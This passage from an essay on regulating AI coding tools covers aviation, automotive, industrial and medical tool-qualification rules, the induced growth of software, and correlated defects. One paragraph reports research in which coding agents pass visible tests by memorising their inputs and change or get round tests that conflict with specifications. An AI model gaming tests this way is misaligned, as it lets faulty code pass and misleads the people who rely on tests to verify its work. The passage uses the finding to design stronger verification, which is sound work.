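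### Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the two documents as one way, though not the only one, to comply with European rules.

Classification starts with the host system. Software is at level A if its failure could be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures. The higher the level, the more reviews and tests the company must carry out.

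A company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these required processes and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group and not official guidance, breaks the rule into four steps:

1. If the company does not use the tool to show that it has met one of the standard's objectives, the tool needs no qualification.
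2. If the tool could put an error into the software, but someone verifies its output independently of the tool, it needs no qualification.
3. If the tool could only miss an error, and someone independently verifies its output and confirms the activity it replaced, it needs no qualification.
4. In all other cases, the company must qualify the tool.

A compiler could corrupt any line of a flight program, but it usually needs no qualification because engineers test the compiled program.

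If a tool does need qualification, the company determines which of three criteria applies:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a program that turns design diagrams into source code.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could only fail to detect an error, but the company also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
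- **Criterion 3:** the tool could only fail to detect an error, and the company relies on it only for the check it performs. An example is a program that checks whether source code follows the company's coding rules.

The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs). TQL-1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for flight software, sets out the full table:

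| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The second row is stricter than the third at levels A and B because it covers tools whose results a company uses to drop a different check. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C requires several checks in a row, each acting as a filter for errors. Dropping a check removes a filter, so the company needs more evidence that the tool works.

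According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool at TQL-1, the top level, has to meet 76 objectives, while a tool at TQL-5, the bottom level, has to meet only 14. At TQL-5, the company can treat the tool as a black box and needs no records of how its maker developed it. The Forum wrote its paper because drone makers had complained that qualification kept them from using helpful tools. It replied that most tools are at TQL-5 and that many need no qualification.

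Pothon also notes that qualification applies only to a tool's use on a specific system, so a company cannot buy a tool that is already qualified for every system. The tool's maker can, however, package evidence for customers to reuse.

### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, covers tools in clause 11 of Part 8. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch) describes how a company evaluates every use of every tool. The company first asks whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave such a fault undetected. If neither is possible, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.

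For each TI2 use, the company lists the ways the tool could fail and estimates how likely it is to prevent or detect each failure. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it will do so, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in every other case. The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
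| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company can point to the tool's record in earlier use, evaluate how its maker developed it, validate it with tests, or choose a tool whose maker followed a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 favours the last two methods.

Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a program that compresses files for release. The program is rated TI2 because it could corrupt a file that goes into the car. But the company can unpack the archive and use a second program to compare the contents with the originals. If that comparison is reliable enough for TD1, the compression program needs no qualification.

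Aviation's rule treats output as either verified or unverified, while the car standard grades the checks. The TD levels are in effect a rough scale for d, without percentages, and they depend on the company's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the infusion pump were a car part, its manufacturer might cite its tests of every routine to claim TD1 for the coding assistant. But those tests use only kilograms, so the right rating for a missing conversion from pounds would be TD3, which would make the assistant TCL3.

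A systematic search for possible failures could prevent this mistake. Wildmoser and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An engineer can go through the tool's internal functions, or go through its output and ask how it could be "too few" or "wrong". A language model has no separate functions for sorting, loading or converting that an engineer could list, so only the second method is practical. Asking whether a dosing routine handles too few units of measurement might reveal the missing conversion before anyone writes a test.

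### Factories and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industrial control systems, divides development tools into three classes by what they produce:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that contributes to the running code, directly or indirectly. A text editor is an example.
- **T2** tools test or verify the design or the code. They can miss a fault but can't create one.
- **T3** tools produce something that contributes to the running code, directly or indirectly, as a compiler does.

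A coding assistant is a T3 tool, and an AI system that only writes tests is T2. Checking the output does not change the class, but it affects what the manufacturer has to do. For T2 and T3 tools, the manufacturer assesses how much it relies on the tool and how the tool might fail. For T3 tools, the manufacturer also needs evidence that the tool works as its specification or manual describes. Without that evidence, the manufacturer must have effective ways to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause.

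An AI system that drafts requirements is harder to classify. IEC 61508 lists requirements tools that generate no code as an example of T1. But if an AI system leaves pounds out of the pump's requirements, the programmer and the tester may both repeat the omission, so its output contributes to the code indirectly. Aviation handles this case better, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software includes requirements among the outputs through which a tool can introduce an error. A requirements tool whose output isn't verified therefore falls under criterion 1.

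The FDA takes a similar approach to the software that manufacturers use to make medical devices. Its guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalised in September 2025, applies to each function of a program separately. A function has high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Deciding without human review whether a finished pump passes inspection would meet this test, but storing staff training records usually would not. The manufacturer matches its testing to the risk and can take later checks into account.

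This guidance mainly concerns software for production and quality management, so it does not clearly cover an assistant that writes the pump's own code. Separate rules on device design require the manufacturer to verify that code.

### The same language model with and without checks

Suppose a company uses a language model to write a routine for an airliner's flight-control program. The routine limits how far the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, can move at high speed. Too much movement could break the tail, so the software is at level A. The routine is required to apply the limit if *either* of two sensors shows an airspeed above 250 knots, but the model writes code that applies it only if *both* do.

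In the first version of the example, the company carries out every check that DO-178C requires at level A. Level A has 71 objectives, and the company must meet 30 of them with independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. A second engineer compares the code with the requirement line by line. A third writes tests from the requirement, including one in which the first sensor reads 260 knots and the second reads 240. The routine fails that test because it does not apply the limit. The company also has to show that each sensor's reading can change the result by itself, which makes this test hard to leave out.

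The language model needs no qualification in this version, because the company verifies all its output independently. It would need none even if the engineers missed the fault, because the rule depends on whether the company performed the checks. A programmer's code would go through the same checks.

In the second version, the model, the prompt and the faulty routine are the same, but the company decides that the model is good enough and stops comparing its code with the requirements. The model now replaces a required check, and its output goes into level-A software, so it falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1, which means meeting all 76 objectives.

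A language model probably could not reach TQL-1. Pothon explains that the requirements for a conventional code generator define every rule for translating a design into source code. The maker then shows that the rules are correct and that the tool follows them. Nobody can write such rules for a language model. The strictest duty therefore works much like a ban on unchecked use, and the company has to return to the first version, in which it uses AI for the writing but still has to check the output.

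Lower stakes would reduce the duty without removing it. If the same model wrote unverified code for level-D software, it would need TQL-4.

The required level changes again if a programmer writes the routine and the language model reviews it. The model can then miss an error but not insert one, so it needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also drops other checks because of its results. TQL-5 partly suits a language model because it treats the tool as a black box, so nobody has to explain the model's inner workings. The company would still have to state what the model should find and show that it finds it, which is much easier for violations of a narrow rule than for "any error in the code".

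### How regulators apply these rules to AI tools

European aviation regulators have accepted the same test for AI. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that "tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Under EASA's approach, an organisation that relies on an AI tool's output in a safety-related activity without this verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is not a binding rule, and the word "may" leaves room for exceptions.

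EASA has yet to turn this into detailed rules for AI tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. EASA's latest concept paper on AI, which closed for comments on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026), mainly extends its guidance to more advanced automation and further AI techniques.

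A separate aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development of machine-learning components. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026. The standard does not obviously help with a language model that writes ordinary code but does not run on the aircraft.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting TS 22440, which addresses the question more directly. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards institute, DIN, includes the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions" in the scope of Part 1. ELISA points to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The text was still a draft in June 2026. Comments on Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence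 — Functional safety and AI systems*.

ISO and IEC guidance already separates AI in a product from AI that helps build it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes the guidance's six usage levels, which run from A1, for AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that has no effect on safety functions. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. A coding assistant would be at B1 or B2, and an AI system that sets the pump's flow rate during treatment would be at A1.

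In the car industry, Zinovyeva and colleagues propose designing coding assistants around how companies accept safety-critical code. Engineers would review the code, trace it to a requirement and check it before adding it to the project. Verification was the function AUMOVIO's developers used most in the trial. In ISO 26262's terms, the aim is a better TD rating, so that nobody has to qualify the language model.

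### Variable output and frequent updates

Qualification works best for predictable tools. Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, argues in *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are always approximate. Charrier doubts that a company can know how a model was trained, estimate how often it errs, or explain its decisions, and concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

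Test results are hard to generalise when a tool's behaviour varies. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that qualification aims to show that a tool is accurate, and that a subset of test cases is enough to do so. This is reasonable for a compiler, which applies the same rules every time. A language model that handles "either sensor" correctly in 500 tests could still get it wrong when an engineer words the requirement differently, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

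A company could instead estimate the tool's failure rate from trials. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives a standard rule: if a tool passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company could claim a rate below about 1 in 1,000. A program with 5,000 AI-written routines might still contain up to five faulty ones on average. The estimate holds only if the trials resemble the real work and the model stays the same.

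Language models change often, and keeping a tool qualified as it changes is difficult even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors by mathematical methods, discusses what qualifying the program under DO-330 would involve. Its developers would need to specify what the program does, plan its verification, track its faults and make sure that engineers use only the qualified version. According to the survey, each release that changes the program's capabilities may require requalification.

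Updates also make it harder to build trust in a tool gradually. Pothon describes how a company can first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and keep its other checks in place. If the company finds from its records that some of those checks never find anything, it can propose dropping them and raise the tool to TQL-4. If the tool used a language model that its provider replaced every few months, the company would have to restart the record each time. It could avoid this by running a fixed copy of a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would miss later improvements.

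These problems matter much less if the company verifies the output. Tan describes checking as separate from generating, so a sound check gives the same result for a piece of code regardless of who or what wrote it. A later model update does not change an elevator routine that engineers have already accepted. But an update can make the company's estimate of how well its checks work out of date, because the new model may make errors that reviewers are not used to looking for.

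### What counts as a check

The rule that verified output needs no qualification depends on how well the verification catches faults. The rule doesn't require a company to measure what share of faults its reviewers catch, and research on AI-written code gives only rough estimates of that share. Tan cites a review of studies in which both experts and novices relied too much on automated advice, and training alone did not prevent the resulting errors. In another study, people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

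Aviation is better protected than most industries because its checks involve more than one person's approval. If an engineer is too tired to notice "both" in the elevator routine, a colleague's test may still catch the error. In an ordinary software company, "verified" may mean that someone glanced at a change and approved it.

Other conditions apply when the reviewer is a second AI model. DO-330 allows a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, but according to Pothon, the checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, the company must run it in suitable conditions, and the first tool must not be able to interfere with it. The company must also avoid a common cause, a single error that affects both tools, for instance by using separate development teams or different technical approaches.

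Two language models may fail the last condition even if different companies made them. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger and more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even between models from different providers. If one model reads "either" as "both", another may make the same mistake, so its agreement is weak evidence that the code is right.

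The condition about interference matters for AI agents too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that, on complex tasks, leading coding agents pass the tests they can see but fail hidden ones, in some cases because their code had memorised the test inputs. Other research found that agents often change or get round tests that conflict with the specification. A company that counts tests as independent verification therefore has to keep at least some of them where the agent can't read or edit them. Standards for critical software go further and require the people who verify it to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developers.

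### Formal proofs and rule checkers

A mathematical proof can check a tool's output without relying on a tired reviewer or a second language model. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model writes a Java program and software turns the program into mathematical models. Three verification programs then check these models against the requirements. If a check fails, the system sends the language model a description of the problem and prompts it for a correction.

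Wei and colleagues tried it on control software for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs ended with fully verified code, compared with none of the 30 runs in which the language model had only one try. Repeated attempts with only the compiler's error messages also failed, so success depended on the verifiers' feedback. They call the result a step toward certification.

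The proof applies to the models that the software extracts from the Java program. If the extraction drops a condition, the proof could succeed even though the program is wrong. In aviation, the company would have to qualify the extraction software and the verifiers if it relied on them in place of required checks. Qualifying them is probably easier than qualifying a language model, because they follow fixed rules, but *ESBMC* shows that it still takes a lot of work.

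Rule checkers are simpler and more limited. They detect forbidden constructions in code. Under DO-178C, a company can use a qualified rule checker to show that its code follows the coding standard, but Pothon notes that the credit goes no further. The faulty elevator routine could pass such a check, because using "both" instead of "either" is not a forbidden construction.

Tan proposes dividing a project into small units and deciding for each one whether AI takes part, which check its output must pass, and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. Tan tried this by dividing the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, into 17 units. A language model wrote the program that defined the spar's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Some of the later stress figures looked good, but Tan had not shown that they would stay stable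 in a more finely divided calculation. Under the method, they therefore could not pass automatically and were left to engineering judgement. Tan designed and ran this single demonstration, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work in a company under deadline pressure.

All these checks depend on a correct statement of what the artifact should do. Tan separates whether a checker is sound from whether the formal requirement captures what people need. For example, a proof could show that the pump's dosing routine always calculates the right rate from a weight in kilograms. If nobody had included pounds in the requirement, the proof would succeed even though nurses can enter the weight in pounds.

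*Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that people can't review code line by line as fast as agents produce it, so they should examine the evidence about the code instead. For the pump, that evidence includes the requirement. An engineer who knows how nurses use the pump is more likely to notice the missing unit in a one-line requirement than in thousands of lines of code.

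## Induced effects: cheaper production and more software

A coding tool can increase the total number of failures even if it makes no more mistakes per change, because it makes software cheaper to produce and people then produce more of it. Environmental assessors see the same kind of induced effect with roads. A new lane makes driving quicker, so people drive more, which adds noise and exhaust.

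### How new lanes bring traffic

The best-known estimate of this effect covers interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared road length and traffic there in 1983, 1993 and 2003, using an equation of this form:

ln(traffic) = constant + ρ × ln(road length) + other characteristics of the city

They measured traffic in vehicle-kilometres and road length in lane-kilometres. The elasticity ρ is roughly the percentage by which traffic grows when road length grows by 1%. Their preferred estimate was 1.03, so adding 10% more lane-kilometres increases driving by about 10%, and each lane ends up about as busy as before.

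Planners may build roads where they expect growth, or to help cities in decline, so a correlation between roads and traffic would not prove that roads cause traffic. Duranton and Turner therefore predicted each city's highways from three old maps, which showed explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898 and a 1947 highway plan. Many highways follow these routes. After allowing for population and geography, the researchers could treat the old routes as unlikely to affect modern traffic except through the roads. When they used one map at a time, the estimate ranged from 0.75 to 1.10. The extra driving came from residents, commercial vehicles and people who moved to the city, and new lanes drew little traffic away from other roads.

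By Duranton and Turner's estimate of the elasticity, new lanes caused only a small part of the growth in traffic between 1983 and 2003. The average area's interstate lanes grew by 12%, which would have increased driving on them by about 13%, but driving roughly doubled.

Assessors trace the effects of a single road through a chain of causes. AASHTO's *Assessing Indirect Effects and Cumulative Impacts under NEPA* (2016), a handbook from the association of US state highway officials, starts with whether the road makes places easier to reach. The assessor then considers whether easier access will change what people build there, and how that building will affect wetlands, farmland or wildlife. At each stage, the assessor compares a future with the road to a "No Build" future without it. The road counts as a cause if the development would not happen "but for" the road, even if the development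 also needs suitable zoning and a water supply.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Consideration of Indirect and Cumulative Impacts* lists surveys, past trends, computer models and expert panels as ways to make the forecast, and recommends no single method. AASHTO warns that a model's numbers are not necessarily more accurate than a qualitative judgement.

### More code per person

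AI tools can have the same effect. Each person produces more software and more people can produce it, so reviewers have less time for each change.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September.

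That doesn't mean each engineer did 45 times as much useful work. Anthropic had put the second-quarter increase at eight times, and its *When AI builds itself* cautioned that even this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic is also an unusually heavy user of its own tools.

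Activity on GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, has grown less, but still very fast. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits (saved sets of changes) rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month. Merged pull requests, which rose fourfold, are a better guide to N, the number of artifacts in the formula for escaped defects, because one pull request can contain many small commits.

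Agents seem to have added to other work more than they replaced it. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September, when they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These numbers imply that all other pull requests also increased, from about 90 million to about 160 million. The comparison is rough, and many of those other pull requests probably contain AI-written code too.

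Some of the added work would not be done without the tools. Anthropic surveyed its staff when they were using Claude for 60% of their work, and they estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the Claude-assisted work. They reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more.

### More people who can write software

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier inferred each user's occupation and judged whether the session had achieved its goal. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, compared with 29% of those by people in other occupations. Management, sales and law were the fastest-growing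 user occupations outside software.

Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Users the classifier rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must apply can count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

But a user who knows the task well can still miss a fault in the software. The clinic manager in the login example may understand appointments well without knowing that a login page should limit password attempts. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's approval, and a login page without that limit could still qualify. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so the study shows who can now produce software but not how much of it reaches host systems.

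### Less time to review each change

If a company produces five times as many changes with the same reviewers, each change gets a fifth of the review time. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load had already roughly doubled. Open-source projects have a further problem because strangers can send them changes. *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* (Hiller, 2026) describes a GitHub analysis from February which found that low-quality AI pull requests were using up maintainers' time. The article gives no figure for the time lost.

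AI reviewers can add code review capacity. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company still expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude generates.

### What happens to escaped defects

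Suppose AI tools write five times as many changes as in the earlier calculation of escaped defects, and hurried reviewers catch 90% of defects instead of 95%.

| | Changes | Serious defects (2%) | Share caught | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| After | 50,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

Ten times as many defects escape, although the tool is no worse per change. The larger volume multiplies the number of escaped defects by five, and the weaker checks double it. A provider that tested its tool on a fixed set of tasks would find the same 2% defect rate both times. To keep the number of escaped defects at 10, the company would have to catch 99% of the defects in its 50,000 changes, or the tool's defect rate would have to fall to 0.2% with the checks still catching 90%.

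The drop to 90% is an assumption. He et al. found no rise in the rate at which developers later undid or fixed changes, so heavier workloads may not weaken the checks this much. If the checks caught 95% of defects, 50 would escape. If they caught 90% and an AI reviewer caught a third of the rest, about 67 would escape.

Some of these defects are more dangerous than others. If most of the extra software consists of small personal tools, a fivefold increase in changes will cause much less than a fivefold increase in harm. The harm would be greater if the extra software included new dosing features for infusion pumps.

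### The baseline problem

The 100 escaped defects are not the tool's net effect, which also depends on the "No Build" forecast for a world without the tool.

Suppose that without the tool, people would have written 10,000 changes by hand, 3% of them with serious defects, and checks would have caught 95% of those defects. Then 15 defects would have escaped. The tool has a lower defect rate than the programmers, but it adds 85 escaped defects because it leads to so much more software. The two totals would be equal only if the programmers' defect rate were 20%.

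The result would be different if some of the 40,000 extra changes repaired old software. The tool would break even if just 85 of them, about 0.2%, each removed an equally serious defect that nobody would otherwise have fixed.

Such repairs do happen. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work. Anthropic sells Claude, and these were not necessarily security fixes, but companies put off this kind of work when it is expensive.

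However, defects still have to be fixed after they are found. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that the bottleneck is now patching them. An assessor should count a repair only once it is running in the host system.

Providers can also argue that much of the extra software would have appeared anyway. US courts have often accepted a similar argument for roads and reservoirs. Kukowski's *Indirect Effects* describes a Georgia case about a reservoir in a county whose population had doubled in ten years. The court found that the reservoir was meant to keep up with growth and did not cause it, so the agency did not have to study the effects of that growth. In *Davis v. Coleman* (1975), by contrast, an appeals court required a full study of a motorway interchange because the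 interchange's real purpose was to open rural land for a research park.

General coding tools have features of both cases. Demand for software was growing before agents became common. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from the UN agency for intellectual property, reports that commits grew by close to 19% a year between 2019 and 2025. But that trend would explain very little of a sixfold rise in one year, and it includes several years of AI assistance. A provider that advertises its tool as a way for anyone to build software also has something in common with the interchange, because AASHTO generally presumes that a road will induce growth if its stated purpose is economic development.

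### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing AI-written changes with similar human ones, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, helps to estimate the tool's relative error rate. This is not enough on its own, because it leaves out the effects of software that would not otherwise exist, including repairs to old code.

A large company could come closer to measuring the combined effect by giving a tool to randomly chosen teams for a year and withholding it from others. It would count the serious defects in all the software each team maintains, old and new, and weight them by the harm they could do. It would have to search both groups' software equally hard and allow the same time for defects to surface. The result would reflect changes in how much software the teams write, how often it contains errors and how they review it. The trial would still miss software that people write outside the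 company, and the provider might have replaced the model by the time it ended.

### Classifying one tool at a time

Even a perfect trial would be hard to use for assigning a tier to a single tool. If regulators kept one coding assistant off the market, most of its customers would probably switch to a rival, so the total amount of software would barely change. Every provider could use this argument to claim that its own assistant adds almost no software. If regulators instead used a world without any coding assistants as the baseline, they would have to decide how much of the total increase in software to attribute to each one.

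A regulator could avoid this problem by estimating induced growth once for all general coding tools, much as road planners share a regional forecast. The estimate could help decide what duties should apply to these tools as a group. It would not help rank them, because the same growth factor would apply to each. Differences in tier would have to come from error rates, safeguards or uses. Classification under the EU AI Act currently has no place for such an estimate, because it depends on a tool's intended purpose, which stays the same when the tool's output rises fivefold.

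A net benefit would not necessarily justify a low tier. The 1978 definitions count an action's effects even if the agency believes they are beneficial on balance. A tool that prevents many failures may still need a test for missing unit conversions. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, since fewer website errors do not help a patient who receives an overdose.

Scrutiny also has induced effects. If a high risk tier makes a careful tool more expensive, companies may make fewer of the software repairs they have put off, or switch to a cheaper tool that makes more mistakes. A regulator that counts the additional software a tool leads people to write should also count the repairs and better code that its rules would prevent.

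## Cumulative effects: many small defects and shared defects

A login page that allows unlimited password attempts does little damage on one bakery's website but a great deal across thousands of sites. Environmental assessors have faced the same problem. According to *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, published by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), agencies that handled many similar permit applications realised in the early 1970s that they had to consider neighbouring ones together. Otherwise, an authority could approve every dam on a river because each had a modest effect, even though their combined effect would wipe out the fish.

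The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a non-binding handbook, quotes the ecologist William Odum on "the tyranny of small decisions". Decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. The handbook's first chapter reports that US agencies wrote about 45,000 short assessments in a typical year and only 450 full impact statements. The short assessments tend to underestimate cumulative effects because they focus on whether a single project is significant. Of 89 sampled from 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

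Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, found provisions on cumulative effects in the assessment laws of 113 countries, but they think poor implementation has left much of the provisions' potential unused. In the United States, the requirement to assess cumulative effects is shrinking. The Department of the Interior dropped its requirement in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

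### How the assessment works

Methods vary, but most of them contain these four steps, shown here for a river:

1. The assessor chooses something to protect, such as the river's salmon.
2. The assessor sets limits of space and time. The natural choice is the whole river basin, even if it crosses a county line, and a period long enough to include past damage and likely future projects.
3. The assessor lists all the pressures on the salmon, whoever causes them. These might be dams, farm run-off, fishing and warmer water.
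4. The assessor compares the total with a threshold, such as the smallest population that can still recover.

Each step involves judgement. If the limits are too wide, the study becomes unmanageable, and if they are too narrow, it misses important effects. Walker and Johnston warn that assessors can't always establish a threshold for a particular resource. In that case, the Council on Environmental Quality suggests comparing the total with regional or national goals.

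Pressures can interact, so their combined effect is not always the sum of their separate effects. Fertiliser, together with warm water from a power station, can cause an algal bloom that removes more oxygen from a river than the two would separately.

A cumulative assessment identifies who causes the harm from other people's projects, which an ordinary assessment may treat as background. Nelson and Shirley see this as a practical advantage because it reveals more ways to reduce the total harm.

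### Splitting a project to avoid assessment

Many laws require an assessment only for projects above a certain size, so a developer can try to avoid one by dividing a large project into smaller ones. The city of Madrid divided the refurbishment of almost its entire urban ring road into 15 sub-projects and considered separately whether each needed an assessment (InforMEA). The whole scheme substantially exceeded the size threshold, and some estimates suggested that it would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The EU's Court of Justice held that developers cannot get round the law by "the splitting of projects" (quoted in JASPERS 2016).

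The environmental news service edie describes a related ruling against Ireland, which had exempted certain projects below a set size. The court agreed with the European Commission that such thresholds leave out cumulative effects and encourage developers to split projects to stay below them. The thresholds also leave out location, although a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place.

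The Commission's draft rule on joint outputs, under which it would assess linked drafting tools as one system, serves the same purpose. But rules against splitting only work if a single project has been split. In the login example, thousands of developers, most of whom have never heard of each other, each accepted a similar piece of code, so there was no single project to split.

### Starting from a power grid

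Suppose 1,000 solar parks each supply 10 megawatts (MW) to a regional power grid, and engineers used coding assistants to write the software that controls each park's connection. An assessor who follows the four steps starts with the grid rather than the assistants.

The thing to protect is the region's electricity supply. The area is the whole connected network, because a disturbance can cross a national border in seconds. The period might be the 15 years until the parks replace their controllers. The pressures include faults in both AI-written and human-written software, ageing lines, storms, cyberattacks and the sudden loss of a large power station. The threshold is the amount of power the grid can lose at once without a blackout, say 3,000 MW.

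Some of these pressures interact. A storm might cause a brief drop in voltage that the grid would normally survive. If faulty software disconnects solar parks whenever the voltage drops, the storm and the fault could together cause a blackout.

The coding assistant is one item on a long list, and the assessor may find that the ageing lines are a bigger danger. The same faulty routine also matters more on a grid with little reserve power. Nelson and Shirley note that courts have treated even a small addition to an already degraded environment as significant. This approach is reasonable for a river but hard to use when setting a tool's risk tier, because the provider would have to know the condition of every grid that its customers' code might reach. The grid's operator is much better placed to make the assessment. For example, it could ask suppliers which tools wrote their controllers and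 find out how many parks depend on the same tool.

### Addition and correlation

The number of parks that depend on the same source matters because of how their failures combine. Suppose each of the 1,000 parks has a 1% chance of containing a defect that disconnects it when the voltage drops.

If the chances are independent, about 10 parks fail when the voltage drops, and the grid loses about 100 MW. If all the parks copied their software from one source, usually none of them fails. But there is a 1% chance that the source contains the defect, in which case they all fail and the grid loses 10,000 MW.

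| | Independent defects | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | About 10 parks fail | No park fails |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 99 |
| Chance of losing more than 3,000 MW | Practically zero | 1% |

Real cases lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the defects of any two parks, N is the number of parks and p is the chance of a defect in each, then

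variance of the number of failures = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, ten times as large as with independent defects. A weak correlation has a large effect because it applies to so many pairs of parks.

Correlation between failures matters when harm rises steeply beyond a threshold. A grid can replace 100 MW of lost supply but not 10,000 MW, and a hospital can send ambulances to neighbouring hospitals only if their systems still work. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, correlation doesn't change the expected harm. A thousand bakeries that each have a 1% chance of losing a day's orders can expect to lose ten days' orders in total, whether or not the failures share a source.

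A shared defect doesn't always cause failures at the same time. If the infusion pumps in a thousand hospitals didn't convert weights from pounds, the overdoses would occur on different days, whenever nurses entered weights in pounds. A report of the first overdose could prevent many of the others. But the solar parks would all fail in the same second, because they all experience the same drop in voltage. The login pages could also fail together, because an attacker can attack them all on the same night.

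Sharing a source also has advantages. Separate defects each need their own investigation, whereas one good test can find a shared defect before anyone installs the software, and one correction can fix it everywhere.

### Whether AI tools make the same mistakes

A coding assistant's output varies between customers, so the defects in their code are only partly correlated. Different assistants may also make the same mistake. The best evidence on this for code comes from a repeat of a well-known experiment.

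N-version programming is meant to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. It works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

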